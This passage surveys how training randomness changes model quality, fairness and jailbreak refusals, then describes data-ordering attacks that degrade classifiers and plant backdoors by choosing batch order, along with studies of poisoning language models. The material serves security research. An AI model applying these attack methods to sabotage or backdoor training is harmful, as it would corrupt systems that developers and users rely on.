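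The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points from the error rates measured for each image, and the observed value was 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, which measures how much the runs differ in quality.

For tasks with two classes, a simpler formula predicts the variance from the average error rate alone:

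error rate / (2n)

Jordan predicts the spread between runs by assuming that they differ little in genuine quality and are calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of them label certain images as cats, about 30% of those images really are cats. For example, the accuracy of a two-class classifier with a 5% error rate on 2,000 test examples should have a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points between runs. The predictions closely matched the measured spread on 511 two-class tasks that Jordan made from CIFAR-10. With more than two classes, Jordan proves only a lower limit on the spread.

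### When a lucky run really is better

Some training recipes do produce models whose quality differs between runs. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google, 1,000 times each on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table compares the standard deviation of the models' test-set scores with the estimated standard deviation of their genuine quality, both in percentage points.

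| Training | On the test set | Genuine quality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Some fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large are much worse than others, so it is worth training it several times and keeping the run that does best on a validation set. Doing the same with BERT-Base mostly overfits the validation set. Stopping training early also leaves real differences between runs, as the CIFAR-10 rows show, and so does setting the learning rate too high. Doubling the best learning rate for the CIFAR-10 classifier raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated variance in genuine quality rose fivefold.

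Runs can also differ in quality on data unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The genuine spread in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Jordan estimates that the best and worst of 50 runs will differ on average by more than a point on sketches. An auditor who cares about unusual inputs therefore can't rely on a small spread on the standard test set.

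### Data order and other sources in generative models

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) made the same kind of comparison on an image generator in *The FID Lottery*. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares 50,000 generated images with real ones, using features extracted by an image-recognition network. A lower score is better. Besides the usual sources of randomness, this generator's training adds fresh random noise at every update. Dufour and colleagues trained about 25 models per condition and scored each one on ten sets of images.

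| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 |
| Training noise only | 0.336 |
| Initial parameters only | 0.294 |
| Data order only | 0.221 |
| Nothing except the hardware | 0.047 |

The average FID was 34.7, and the standard deviation with all three sources varying was about 1.3% of that. Varying only the data order produced half of this standard deviation, or a quarter of the variance. The variances from the three sources, each varied alone, add up to 129% of the variance when all three vary. The excess could arise because the effect of one source depends on the others, but it could also be chance. A standard deviation estimated from 25 runs has an error of about 14%, so the ranking of the three sources is also uncertain.

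The last row is more surprising, because hardware nondeterminism alone left the final weights 5% to 6% apart in most runs, yet the FID hardly changed. Generating new images from a single model changed it more. But in Jordan's classifier, a tiny change to one weight eventually produced almost the full disagreement between runs. Small changes to many individual images could cancel out in the FID, but that can't fully explain the result, since changing the data order moved the FID much more. Small differences don't always grow to the full spread between runs, at least in the score that matters, so the control with every seed fixed is worth running.

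There is less evidence on data order for language models. Kim and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter model five times per condition, on hardware configured so that identical seeds gave identical results. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both the initial parameters and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. The experiment shows that either source can cause substantial variation. With five runs, however, the 95% interval for a standard deviation extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, which is too wide to tell which source causes more.

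Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found a hint that data order matters somewhat more than the initial parameters. They estimated how far each training example moved a model towards its final parameters, then compared which subjects had the most influence at each point in training. In a 160-million-parameter model, these patterns were very similar when only the initial parameters changed and varied somewhat more when the data order changed. They used only three runs of each kind, and the comparison doesn't cover accuracy. Changing the order also changes which texts are available to sample at each point, so some of the extra variation may come from the measurement.

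The 50 PolyPythias runs, including the five originals, give a broader view of variation in pretraining, although most of them change the initial parameters and the batches together. van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy was generally consistent across the seeds of each size. The only two exceptions were among the ten runs of the largest model, with 410 million parameters, and both also had sudden spikes in their training loss. Two failures are too few to show that failures become more common with size, but they show that a recipe that is stable at one size can occasionally fail at another.

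Runs with similar accuracy still answered some questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 updates, then settled near 0.5 for the rest of training.

### Fine-tuning the same examples in different orders

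Data order can matter a lot when a model learns from only a few examples. In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples* (2026), Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues fine-tuned three language models to translate from English into Afrikaans, German or Filipino. They drew ten random subsets of the data and trained on ten shuffles of each. They split the variance in translation scores into variation between shuffles of the same subset and variation between the subsets' average scores.

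With 100 examples, the shuffle accounted for 53% to 90% of the variance, depending on the model and language. With 500 examples, the range was 65% to 94%. The method slightly understates the effect of shuffling, because the subset averages would differ by chance even if the choice of examples had no effect. In that case, the calculation would assign only about 91% of the variance to the shuffle. Where the shuffle's share was highest, there is therefore no clear sign that the choice of subset mattered.

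These were random subsets of one dataset, so carefully selected examples could still make a larger difference. Flores and colleagues reshuffled the examples by changing the training seed, and checked that the order changed. If the same seed also controlled dropout, part of the variation they attribute to order came from dropout.

They also followed several shuffles of the English–Filipino data one example at a time. In one shuffle, the model saw the word *panalangin* (prayer) at update 91 and began to use it in the wrong places. After several epochs, it still misused it in 253 of 1,012 test sentences. In another shuffle, the model saw the word at update 14 and didn't develop this problem.

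In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a smaller spread when they trained models on the models' own answers to mathematics problems. They repeated the training in different data orders and averaged several measures of success over six benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.2 on average over three orders, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Before this training, the model scored 43.7 at its best setting, so the choice of order can't explain the improvement.

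The second model, from DeepSeek, scored 32.7 before training and averaged 33.5 after it over six orders, with a standard deviation of 0.3. All six runs beat the untrained model, so the gain is repeatable on these questions. But repeating the training does not test whether the gain would hold on a new set of questions. When Li and colleagues resampled the questions for their main run of this model, the 95% interval for the gain included zero.

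After each update, the model generates the answers for its next batch, so changing the order also changes the later training data. The experiment therefore tests how sensitive the whole training recipe is to order, rather than the effect of reshuffling a fixed dataset.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two methods, a developer needs the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, δ. The usual choices are a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ (80% power). The number of runs needed for each method is then

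2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The formula assumes that scores are roughly normally distributed and that both methods have the same spread. With a standard deviation of 0.15 points, as in the CIFAR-10 experiment, detecting a gain of 0.1 points takes 15.7 × 2.25 = 35.3 runs, which rounds up to 36.

| True gain in accuracy | Runs per method |
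|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 142 |
| 0.1 points | 36 |
| 0.2 points | 9 |
| 0.3 points | 4 |

The smallest numbers are slightly too low, because the developer must also estimate the standard deviation from the runs. Adding one or two runs per method roughly corrects for this. A few trial runs give a poor estimate of the total needed. With three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. If a developer calculates from three trial runs that 36 are needed, the true number could be anywhere from 10 to about 1,400. A published standard deviation for a similar recipe is often a better starting point.

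Using the same seeds for both methods doesn't help much in long training runs, because changing the method alone makes the runs diverge. Dufour and colleagues tested whether a good seed stays good by combining ten sets of initial parameters with 15 choices of data order and training noise. The set of initial parameters with the best average came first for only five of the 15 choices.

A larger test set can greatly reduce the number of training runs needed. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, most of the spread between runs came from independent errors on the 10,000 test images. With 100,000 similar images, the standard deviation should fall from 0.15 to about 0.06 points, and detecting a gain of 0.1 points would take about six runs per method instead of 36. This doesn't work for recipes such as BERT-Large fine-tuning, where the models themselves differ in quality.

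### When only one run is affordable

A developer who can train each method only once can't measure the spread between runs, but can still judge whether a difference is large enough to take seriously by using an estimate of the standard deviation between runs, σ, from elsewhere. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so it must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the 5% level. If σ is 0.15 points, the difference must exceed about 0.42 points.

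Researchers can estimate σ from smaller models trained with the same recipe. Dufour and colleagues found that the relative spread in FID stayed at about 1% to 2% across four model sizes and most of training, with a median of 1.3%. With that median, the 2.8σ rule gives a threshold of 3.6%. In different places, they suggest treating gaps below 1.3%, 2% or 3–4% as inconclusive, but only the 3–4% cutoff agrees with this calculation. Smaller models don't always give a reliable estimate, since BERT-Large's standard deviation was almost three times BERT-Base's.

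For a two-class task, Jordan's formula estimates the standard deviation in accuracy between runs from a single run. A classifier with a 5% error rate on 2,000 test examples has an estimated standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points, so it would need to beat a similar classifier by about one point for the difference to be unlikely to come from variation between runs. This threshold is too low if training is unstable or the test data differ from the training data.

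A developer without enough computation to repeat pretraining can often repeat fine-tuning with several shuffles, then report that the error bar covers only the fine-tuning. Scoring the model on more test examples also helps. Scoring one image generator on more sets of generated images reduces the noise in its own score, but doesn't measure the variation between training runs. In the FID experiment, retraining caused 3.2 times as much variation as generating new images from the same model.

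Differences in training speed can also come from the seed. For the largest generator that Dufour and colleagues tested, the run with the best seed took 1 million updates to reach the score that the run with the worst seed reached in 2 million. So a method that appears to make training 1.3 times faster in a single run may only have had a better seed. A developer who has only one run should check the loss curve for spikes and state next to the score that it comes from one run.

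## Checking for differences in behaviour that average scores hide

Two runs with almost the same average score can still give different answers to many individual questions. For example, two models could each get eight answers right on a ten-question test but miss different questions.

| Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | wrong | right |
| 3 and 4 | right | wrong |
| 5 to 10 | right | right |

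Both models score 80%, but they disagree on four of the ten answers. If both had instead given the same wrong answers to questions 1 and 2, they would still have scored 80% but agreed on all ten. A developer who records only the score can't tell these cases apart.

### Prediction disagreement

Prediction disagreement is the share of inputs on which two models give different outputs. For two models with the same error rate, it can range from zero to twice that rate. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers and found that their disagreement was usually close to their error rate. Pairs that started from the same parameters and saw the same images in different orders disagreed only slightly less, mostly at 77% to 100% of the error rate.

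Jiang and colleagues prove that the rate at which two runs disagree equals their error rate, on average, if the runs are calibrated as a group, which Jordan also assumed when predicting the spread between runs. For example, if 30% of runs label each image in a set as a cat and 70% label it as a dog, two random runs disagree on an image with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Calibration means that 30% of these images really are cats, so a random run is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, also 42%. Where calibration holds, a developer can therefore estimate a classifier's error rate without labelled test images by training it twice and counting disagreements.

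Researchers also call this kind of disagreement predictive multiplicity, and companies call it churn. According to *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026), it matters because decisions about people can become arbitrary, and because a retrained model can disrupt systems built around the old one without being more accurate. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured it by fine-tuning one language model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, accuracy averaged 92.0% with a standard deviation of only 0.07 points, yet two runs gave different answers about 4% of the time.

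### Underspecification

A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data like the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a problem when the models behave differently on other data, because their scores on the usual test are too similar to choose between them.

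A fault caused by an underspecified training recipe appears in some models and not others, whereas a fault in the data should appear in all of them. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks did predict cancer in the training data, so every run would probably learn to rely on them. Retraining with a few seeds therefore helps to tell the two problems apart.

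D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

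Two runs disagreed on 25% of ordinary photographs of certain kinds of objects, and on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of objects in unusual settings. Accuracy on the unusual photographs was only 26%, which allows more disagreement. But the same problem appeared in a more practical test of ten classifiers for a diabetic eye disease. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

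McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

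### Shuffle seeds and the rule a model learns

Those experiments don't isolate data order, because the seed also changed other things, such as initial parameters. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) varied the shuffle separately, on a task whose training data fits two different rules.

Researchers trained 270 small networks similar to language models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Under one rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. Under the other, the brackets must also nest properly. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `(()`, and the training data contained only strings on which the rules agree. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as `)(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but doesn't nest properly.

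All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and many fell in between. Another 18 relied on the first bracket alone, a shortcut they didn't use on familiar strings.

The number of layers and the weight decay had the largest influence on which rule a model followed. With those settings fixed, the shuffle seed and the initialization seed had similar effects. Changing either one often moved accuracy on the unfamiliar strings by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. So a shuffle can affect which rule a model applies, at least in very small models on a task designed to be ambiguous.

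Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a model would follow without using any unfamiliar strings. In some models with two or three layers, the attention on familiar strings visibly tracked the nesting, and 96% of these models later mostly followed the nesting rule. But about a third of the models that followed that rule showed no such pattern, so its absence is only weak evidence that a model won't follow the rule.

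### Gaps between groups of people

Differences between runs can also change how fairly a model treats different groups. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000. They measured fairness by average odds, which averages the gaps between men and women in two rates: the share of high earners the model identifies and the share of low earners it wrongly labels as high earners. If the first rate differs by 10 points and the second by 4, the average-odds gap is 7 points.

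Fifty networks trained in the same data order from different initial parameters had fairness gaps that rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the initial parameters were the same and the order differed, the correlation was 0.04. The results were similar on two other datasets, so data order was the main source of variation in these networks.

The model's predictions were least stable for the smallest group, high-earning women. Between epochs 100 and 300, the share of people whose predicted class changed at least once was almost twice as high in this group as in any other. The fairness gap depends on each group's error rates, so unstable predictions for one small group make the gap unstable too.

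The most recent updates had the strongest influence, as in the averaging example with a fixed learning rate. Ganesh and colleagues trained 1,000 checkpoints from different runs on the same sequence of batches. After one epoch, the checkpoints had similar fairness gaps, regardless of their earlier training. Ending an epoch with batches containing equal numbers of high- and low-earning women reduced the gap about as well as standard methods for reducing bias.

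Because of this recency effect, it may be possible to estimate the variation between runs from a single run, with less compute. If the last epoch's order largely determines the fairness gap, the gap should vary about as much across successive epochs of one run as it does across separate runs. Ganesh and colleagues compared 200 runs with epochs 100 to 300 of a single run and found nearly the same distribution of gaps. This method probably won't work if the learning rate falls towards zero, because the last checkpoints will then be almost the same model. It also can't be used when training makes only one pass over the data.

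Later evidence supports the warning about fairness more clearly than the claim that order dominates. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned parts of a speech-recognition model with different seeds, starting from the same parameters each time. Across six seeds, word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a more varied collection. For Black speakers in a third collection, the error rate varied by 4.68 points.

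They also varied how heavily the model compressed the audio. In a balanced comparison of nine runs, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8%. But for the gaps by gender and age, compression accounted for about 90%. Training on about twice as much audio, from a wider range of recordings, made the seed matter much less.

The seed could affect these runs only through data order and dropout. Turning dropout off reduced the standard deviation of the ethnic gap to 78% of its previous value. Order probably caused much of the remaining variation, but Ginjala and colleagues hadn't ruled out hardware nondeterminism, and this test used only four seeds. In the bracket task, initial parameters mattered as much as order, and Jordan found the same for accuracy in longer runs of an image classifier. Fixing only the initial parameters or only the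 order may therefore not make a model's fairness repeatable.

Ginjala and colleagues derive a reporting rule from their results. They divide the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates by the overall error rate. If two systems have one run each, their values on this measure must differ by more than 0.30 to exceed the variation between seeds. When both systems have an overall error rate of 10%, this means their gaps must differ by more than 3 percentage points. The threshold is a rough estimate from six runs of one model, so other developers need to measure their own.

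### Which prompts a model refuses

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, then test them with prompts written to get past this training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second model trained on the same data would fail on the same prompts.

Chang and colleagues started with 75 models from a public collection, each with a billion parameters. The models were trained on 25 data recipes (combinations of text sources and filtering), with three pretraining runs per recipe. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They collected 20 answers from each of these models to each of 3,212 test prompts. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal, which gave each model a non-refusal rate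 for every prompt.

To compare two models, they correlated these rates across the prompts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two models' rates rose and fell together exactly. Twenty answers give a rough estimate of each rate (if the true rate is 50%, the estimate's standard deviation is about 11 percentage points), so they corrected the correlations for this noise.

| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
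|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the recipe | 0.779 |

The three kinds of pair ranked in this order for all 25 recipes. Sharing a run raised the correlation by 0.173, while sharing only a recipe raised it by 0.032. A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some prompts are hard for every model to refuse and others are easy. When Chang and colleagues removed the average effects of the request and of the attack method from a subset of prompts, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

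The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the safety-training seed. However, the particular run largely determines where a model's weak points are.

### Repeating a run from the same seed

A pretraining seed in this collection fixes both the initial parameters and the data order. Chang and colleagues tested whether the seed explains the pattern of refusals by pretraining one model twice more from its original seed, then giving the new models the same safety training. The average correlation among the original and the two reruns was 0.844. For the same data recipe, it was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from a single run.

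Repeating the seed therefore recovered only about 18% of the advantage of sharing a run. Hardware nondeterminism had changed the parameters after the first update. By the end of pretraining, the distance between the parameters of the first rerun and the original was 94% of the distance between those of two runs with different seeds.

Even the small increase in similarity from sharing a seed is uncertain. The first rerun also had a correlation of about 0.828 with the two models from other seeds, so part of its higher correlation did not come from sharing a seed. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed were slightly less alike than runs with different seeds.

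Two further runs separated the effect of the initial parameters from that of the data order. One used the first model's initial parameters and the second model's data order, and the other did the reverse. Sharing either one alone had no detectable effect on the correlation, which was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initial parameters, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

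This doesn't show that the effect is zero. The 95% intervals extend only about 0.008 either way, but they account for the choice of prompts, not of runs. When Chang and colleagues allowed for differences between the four pretrained models, the standard errors were about 0.04 to 0.05, larger than the advantage of sharing a seed.

The experiment also tested order directly, because the safety-training seed changed only the order of the examples. Two models from the same pretraining run saw the same safety examples in different orders and had nearly identical patterns of refusals. In pretraining, changing the seed altered the pattern a great deal, but so did repeating the run without changing anything. The 0.811 therefore measures the effect of a different pretraining run, whatever made it different, and can't be attributed specifically to data order.

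### What a safety test of one model can show

A safety test of one checkpoint is evidence about one training run. The result applies directly if the developer releases that exact checkpoint, but a model pretrained again, even with the same data and seed, needs its own tests.

In 67% of pairs of models from the same pretraining run, the same attack method worked best on both models. This fell to 27% for pairs from different runs of the same recipe. A developer who fixes only the weaknesses found in one run may therefore leave different ones in the next. Testing several runs is better than testing one for finding out which weaknesses come from the data.

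Comparisons between data recipes need several runs too. Chang and colleagues ranked pairs of recipes by their average non-refusal rate, using all six models from each. Choosing one model per recipe gave the opposite ranking 23.4% of the time. The true error rate may be somewhat higher, because each chosen model was also included in its recipe's average. A single model's rate had a standard error of 3.4 points as an estimate of its recipe's average, and the recipes differed by about the same amount. Using three pretraining runs per recipe reduced the standard error to 2.0 points.

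These figures come from models with at most a billion parameters, all from one family and with similar safety training. The advantage of sharing a run also appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with different safety data. Nobody has yet repeated the study on models of the size that companies release, which may refuse more consistently after more thorough safety training.

The judge model also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but human review lowered this to 27.8%. Human labels for four of the models still showed that models from the same run were more alike, by 0.156, compared with 0.203 using the judge's labels for the same answers. The similarity within runs is therefore more trustworthy than the exact non-refusal rates.

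### Comparing runs answer by answer

To find these differences, a developer needs to save every model's output for every test input. If outputs are partly random, one answer per prompt isn't enough, because a model that refuses a prompt half the time will give different results in half of all pairs of trials. The developer can separate this randomness from real differences between models by comparing rates over many answers and scoring the same model twice as a baseline.

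The test should include small groups and unfamiliar conditions that matter in use, since ordinary test data can miss the largest differences. If runs disagree on important cases, a developer can combine several models and pass a case to a person when the models disagree. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, in medical tasks, ensembles that could decline to answer gave fewer conflicting predictions and were more accurate. A developer who uses this method must train and run several models and have people with time to review the undecided cases.

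## Attacks that change only the order of the data

Developers who compare several training runs usually assume that the order in each one was random. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker chooses the order. Without altering any images, text or labels, they made image classifiers almost useless, slowed training, and taught a classifier to respond to a hidden signal. The largest effects occurred in small models, under conditions that would be easy to notice or avoid.

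### What the attacker controls

The attacker has taken over a component between the stored data and the model. Shumailov and colleagues write that this could be the operating system that handles file requests, the disk, the distributed storage system, the software that draws random samples, or the part of the training program that fetches data ahead of time. In a large project, different teams or companies may run these parts. The attacker can read the examples and decide when to send them, but can't change them.

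In the white-box version, the attacker can also compute the model's loss on any example. In the black-box version, the attacker never sees the model, so it trains a small substitute, called a surrogate, on the same batches and uses the surrogate's losses to estimate the model's. A black-box attacker also starts with no knowledge of the dataset, so it collects the data during the first epoch, while the model receives ordinary random batches.

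### Reordering, regrouping and replacing

The paper describes three kinds of interference:

- Reordering keeps each batch intact and changes the sequence of the batches.
- Regrouping moves examples from one batch to another, but each example still appears once per epoch. The paper calls this "reshuffling", which has nothing to do with random reshuffling.
- Replacing repeats some examples and leaves others out.

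Replacing changes which data the model learns from, so it is an attack on the selection of data as well as its order.

In theory, the attacker looks for an order that makes the second-order term in the expansion of an epoch counteract training. Computing that term for many orders would take too long, so the attacks sort the data by loss instead, because a large loss usually means a large gradient. When easy and hard examples arrive in separate groups, the model spends part of each epoch learning from an unrepresentative sample, then forgets some of what it learned while training on another.

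Regrouping examples into different batches gives an attacker much more control than reordering the batches. Suppose a large dataset is half 0s and half 1s. A random batch of 100 will contain between 40 and 60 ones about 96% of the time, so nearly every batch is roughly representative and reordering the batches can't have much effect. An attacker who can regroup the examples can send batches of only 0s followed by batches of only 1s.

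### How much accuracy the attacks cost

Shumailov and colleagues attacked two image classifiers and one text classifier. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and AGNews is a set of news articles sorted by topic. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four ways of sorting by loss.

| What the attacker changed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
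| The sequence of whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Which examples share a batch | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

Reordering lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 11 to 12 points, far more than the usual variation between seeds, but had almost no effect on the text classifier.

The last row is easy to misread because each figure comes from the epoch with the best test loss. For the regrouped runs, this was the first epoch, when the attacker was still collecting data, so the 26% to 31% on CIFAR-10 is the accuracy after one epoch of ordinary training. Once the attack began, the image classifiers did little better than guessing in almost every epoch, so the attack was more destructive than the table suggests. The differences within the row arose before the attack started, so they aren't evidence of which way of sorting does the most harm.

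Such a large failure is also easy to detect if the developer tests on held-out data. The regrouped CIFAR-100 runs had training accuracies of 96% or more, so training accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure.

### One bad epoch

A second experiment attacked only the tenth epoch of a CIFAR-10 run and used random order for the rest. In the worst case, where every batch contained a single class, the damage lasted for more than 90 epochs. In another run, the attack sorted whole batches from lowest to highest loss during the tenth epoch, and accuracy was still about 3 points lower at epoch 100.

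If the recency effect were the only cause, the network would recover quickly, but the bad epoch may have moved it into a different valley of the loss. The error bars in this experiment's plot show variation between batches, not between runs, so the 3-point figure is less certain than the collapse right after the attack.

### Conditions behind the large effects

The learning rate is probably the most important condition. The CIFAR-10 experiment used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.1, 100 times the usual default. In the averaging example with fifty 0s followed by fifty 1s, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 changes the final θ from 0.995 to 0.51, close to the true average. Shumailov and colleagues tried many settings and concluded that the attacks work only if the learning rate is high enough. The surrogate must also learn something without converging immediately.

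Theory also suggests that a low learning rate gives some protection. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) analyzed orders chosen by an adversary in problems where one set of parameters is trained to lower a loss and another to raise it. With enough epochs, the error still shrinks roughly as 1/K² after K epochs. The paper presents this as support for the attacks, since random orders do better. But the result also means that an attacker who must use every example once per epoch can delay training but can't stop it from converging, at least on the well-behaved problems the paper covers.

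The attack's effect also depends on whether the batches stay the same from epoch to epoch. In the extended results of Shumailov and colleagues, reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about 1.6 points when the batches were redrawn every epoch, as standard data loaders do. Part of the 11-to-12-point loss may therefore come from repeatedly showing the model the same groups of images. Comparing the attack with training on fixed batches in random order would separate the effect of repeating the groups from the effect of the attack's ordering.

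Regrouping may also have been unusually harmful to these image classifiers because they use batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using averages from the current batch during training and running averages during testing. If every training batch is unusual, the network never trains under the conditions in which it is tested.

The datasets were small, training lasted 50 to 200 epochs, and the accuracies come from single runs. These experiments are good evidence that an attacker can ruin training by choosing the order of the data, but they give little idea of how much damage to expect with a different training setup.

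### Planting a backdoor with unaltered images

A backdoor makes a model behave normally unless its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant one by adding the trigger to some training images and giving them the wrong label. Shumailov and colleagues looked for genuine images that would have nearly the same effect on the model's parameters as these altered ones.

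This is possible because an update uses only the average gradient of a batch. In the averaging example, the gradient for a number a is θ − a. A batch of eight genuine 1s and two genuine 0s has an average gradient of θ − 0.8, so it produces the same update as a batch of ten forged examples with the value 0.8. A neural network has far too many parameters for an exact match, but a rough match can be enough, and a larger dataset gives the attacker more images to choose from.

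The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally for ten epochs and then trained it on ten specially chosen batches. Each trigger was a pattern covering about 30% of the image. The table shows how often the model assigned images with a trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

| Training | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 10% | 10% |
| Images altered to include the trigger | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
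| Flag-like trigger, white-box | 91% | 77% | 69% |
| Flag-like trigger, black-box | 56% | 49% | 68% |
| White-lines trigger, white-box | 34% | 25% | 22% |
| White-lines trigger, black-box | 18% | 17% | 16% |

The paper's main success rates are 91% ± 13 with access to the model and 68% ± 19 without it. These are the best results for the more successful trigger, and they come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, the success rate fell from 91% to 56% without access to the model. The ± values describe the spread between target classes, not the variation between repeated training runs.

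The backdoor is nevertheless more worrying than the loss of accuracy, because ordinary tests don't reveal it. Accuracy on normal images stayed between 78% and 83%, about the same as without an attack. Even when the flag-like trigger didn't produce the chosen class, it often caused a different error. In the black-box runs, the model misclassified about 80% of the images with this trigger.

This attack used replacement, so it doesn't show that order alone can plant a backdoor. But with a large dataset, an attacker might be able to build the ten batches from images not yet used in that epoch and then send the rest as usual, so each image would still appear exactly once.

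A post by the researchers on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that a company could make a credit-scoring model secretly sexist by using representative data but starting training with ten rich men and ten poor women. Their paper didn't test this, and the recency effect makes it doubtful that the first 20 examples would still affect the finished model. An auditor checking for such manipulation should therefore pay particular attention to the end of training.

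### A weaker effect in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organizations, called clients, train on their own data and send only their model updates to a central server. The server can't see the data or its order, so federated learning seems well suited to an ordering attack.

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) reran the 2021 attack in this setting as a baseline for its own. The attacker controlled up to 10% of the 100 clients, and 10 clients took part in each round. The ordering attack lowered test accuracy by only 1.7 to 3.7 points on three image models. One would expect a smaller effect, since on average nine of the ten updates in a round came from honest clients. The experiment tests the attack in a new setting and does not replicate the original results, and no one appears to have published an independent replication.

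Their own attack lowered accuracy by 9 to 19 points. It repeatedly feeds the model hard examples, so it changes the selection of data as well as the order, though they describe it as changing the order of clean data. The comparison suggests that an attacker gains much more from choosing how often examples appear than from choosing when they appear.

Servers can defend against attacks by discarding or down-weighting unusual updates, but these defences work poorly against ordering attacks because the updates come from genuine examples with correct labels. On one CIFAR-10 model, six such defences reduced the loss from the ordering attack from 3.7 points to between 1.6 and 2.9. They reduced the loss from Liu and colleagues' stronger method from 19.3 points to between 8 and 13.

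### Evidence from language models

No one appears to have published a test of an attack that changes only the order of a large language model's pretraining data. Research on poisoned training data usually assumes an attacker with different powers. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, lets the attacker add documents but explicitly rules out control over their order, and inserts the documents at random positions.

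*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) varied the position of altered examples while fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters. The attack worked better when these examples were spread evenly through training than when they were all at the beginning or the end. Further training on clean data reduced its success rate almost to zero. Because an ordinary shuffle already spreads examples evenly, an attacker who has already altered some of the data may gain little from controlling its position.

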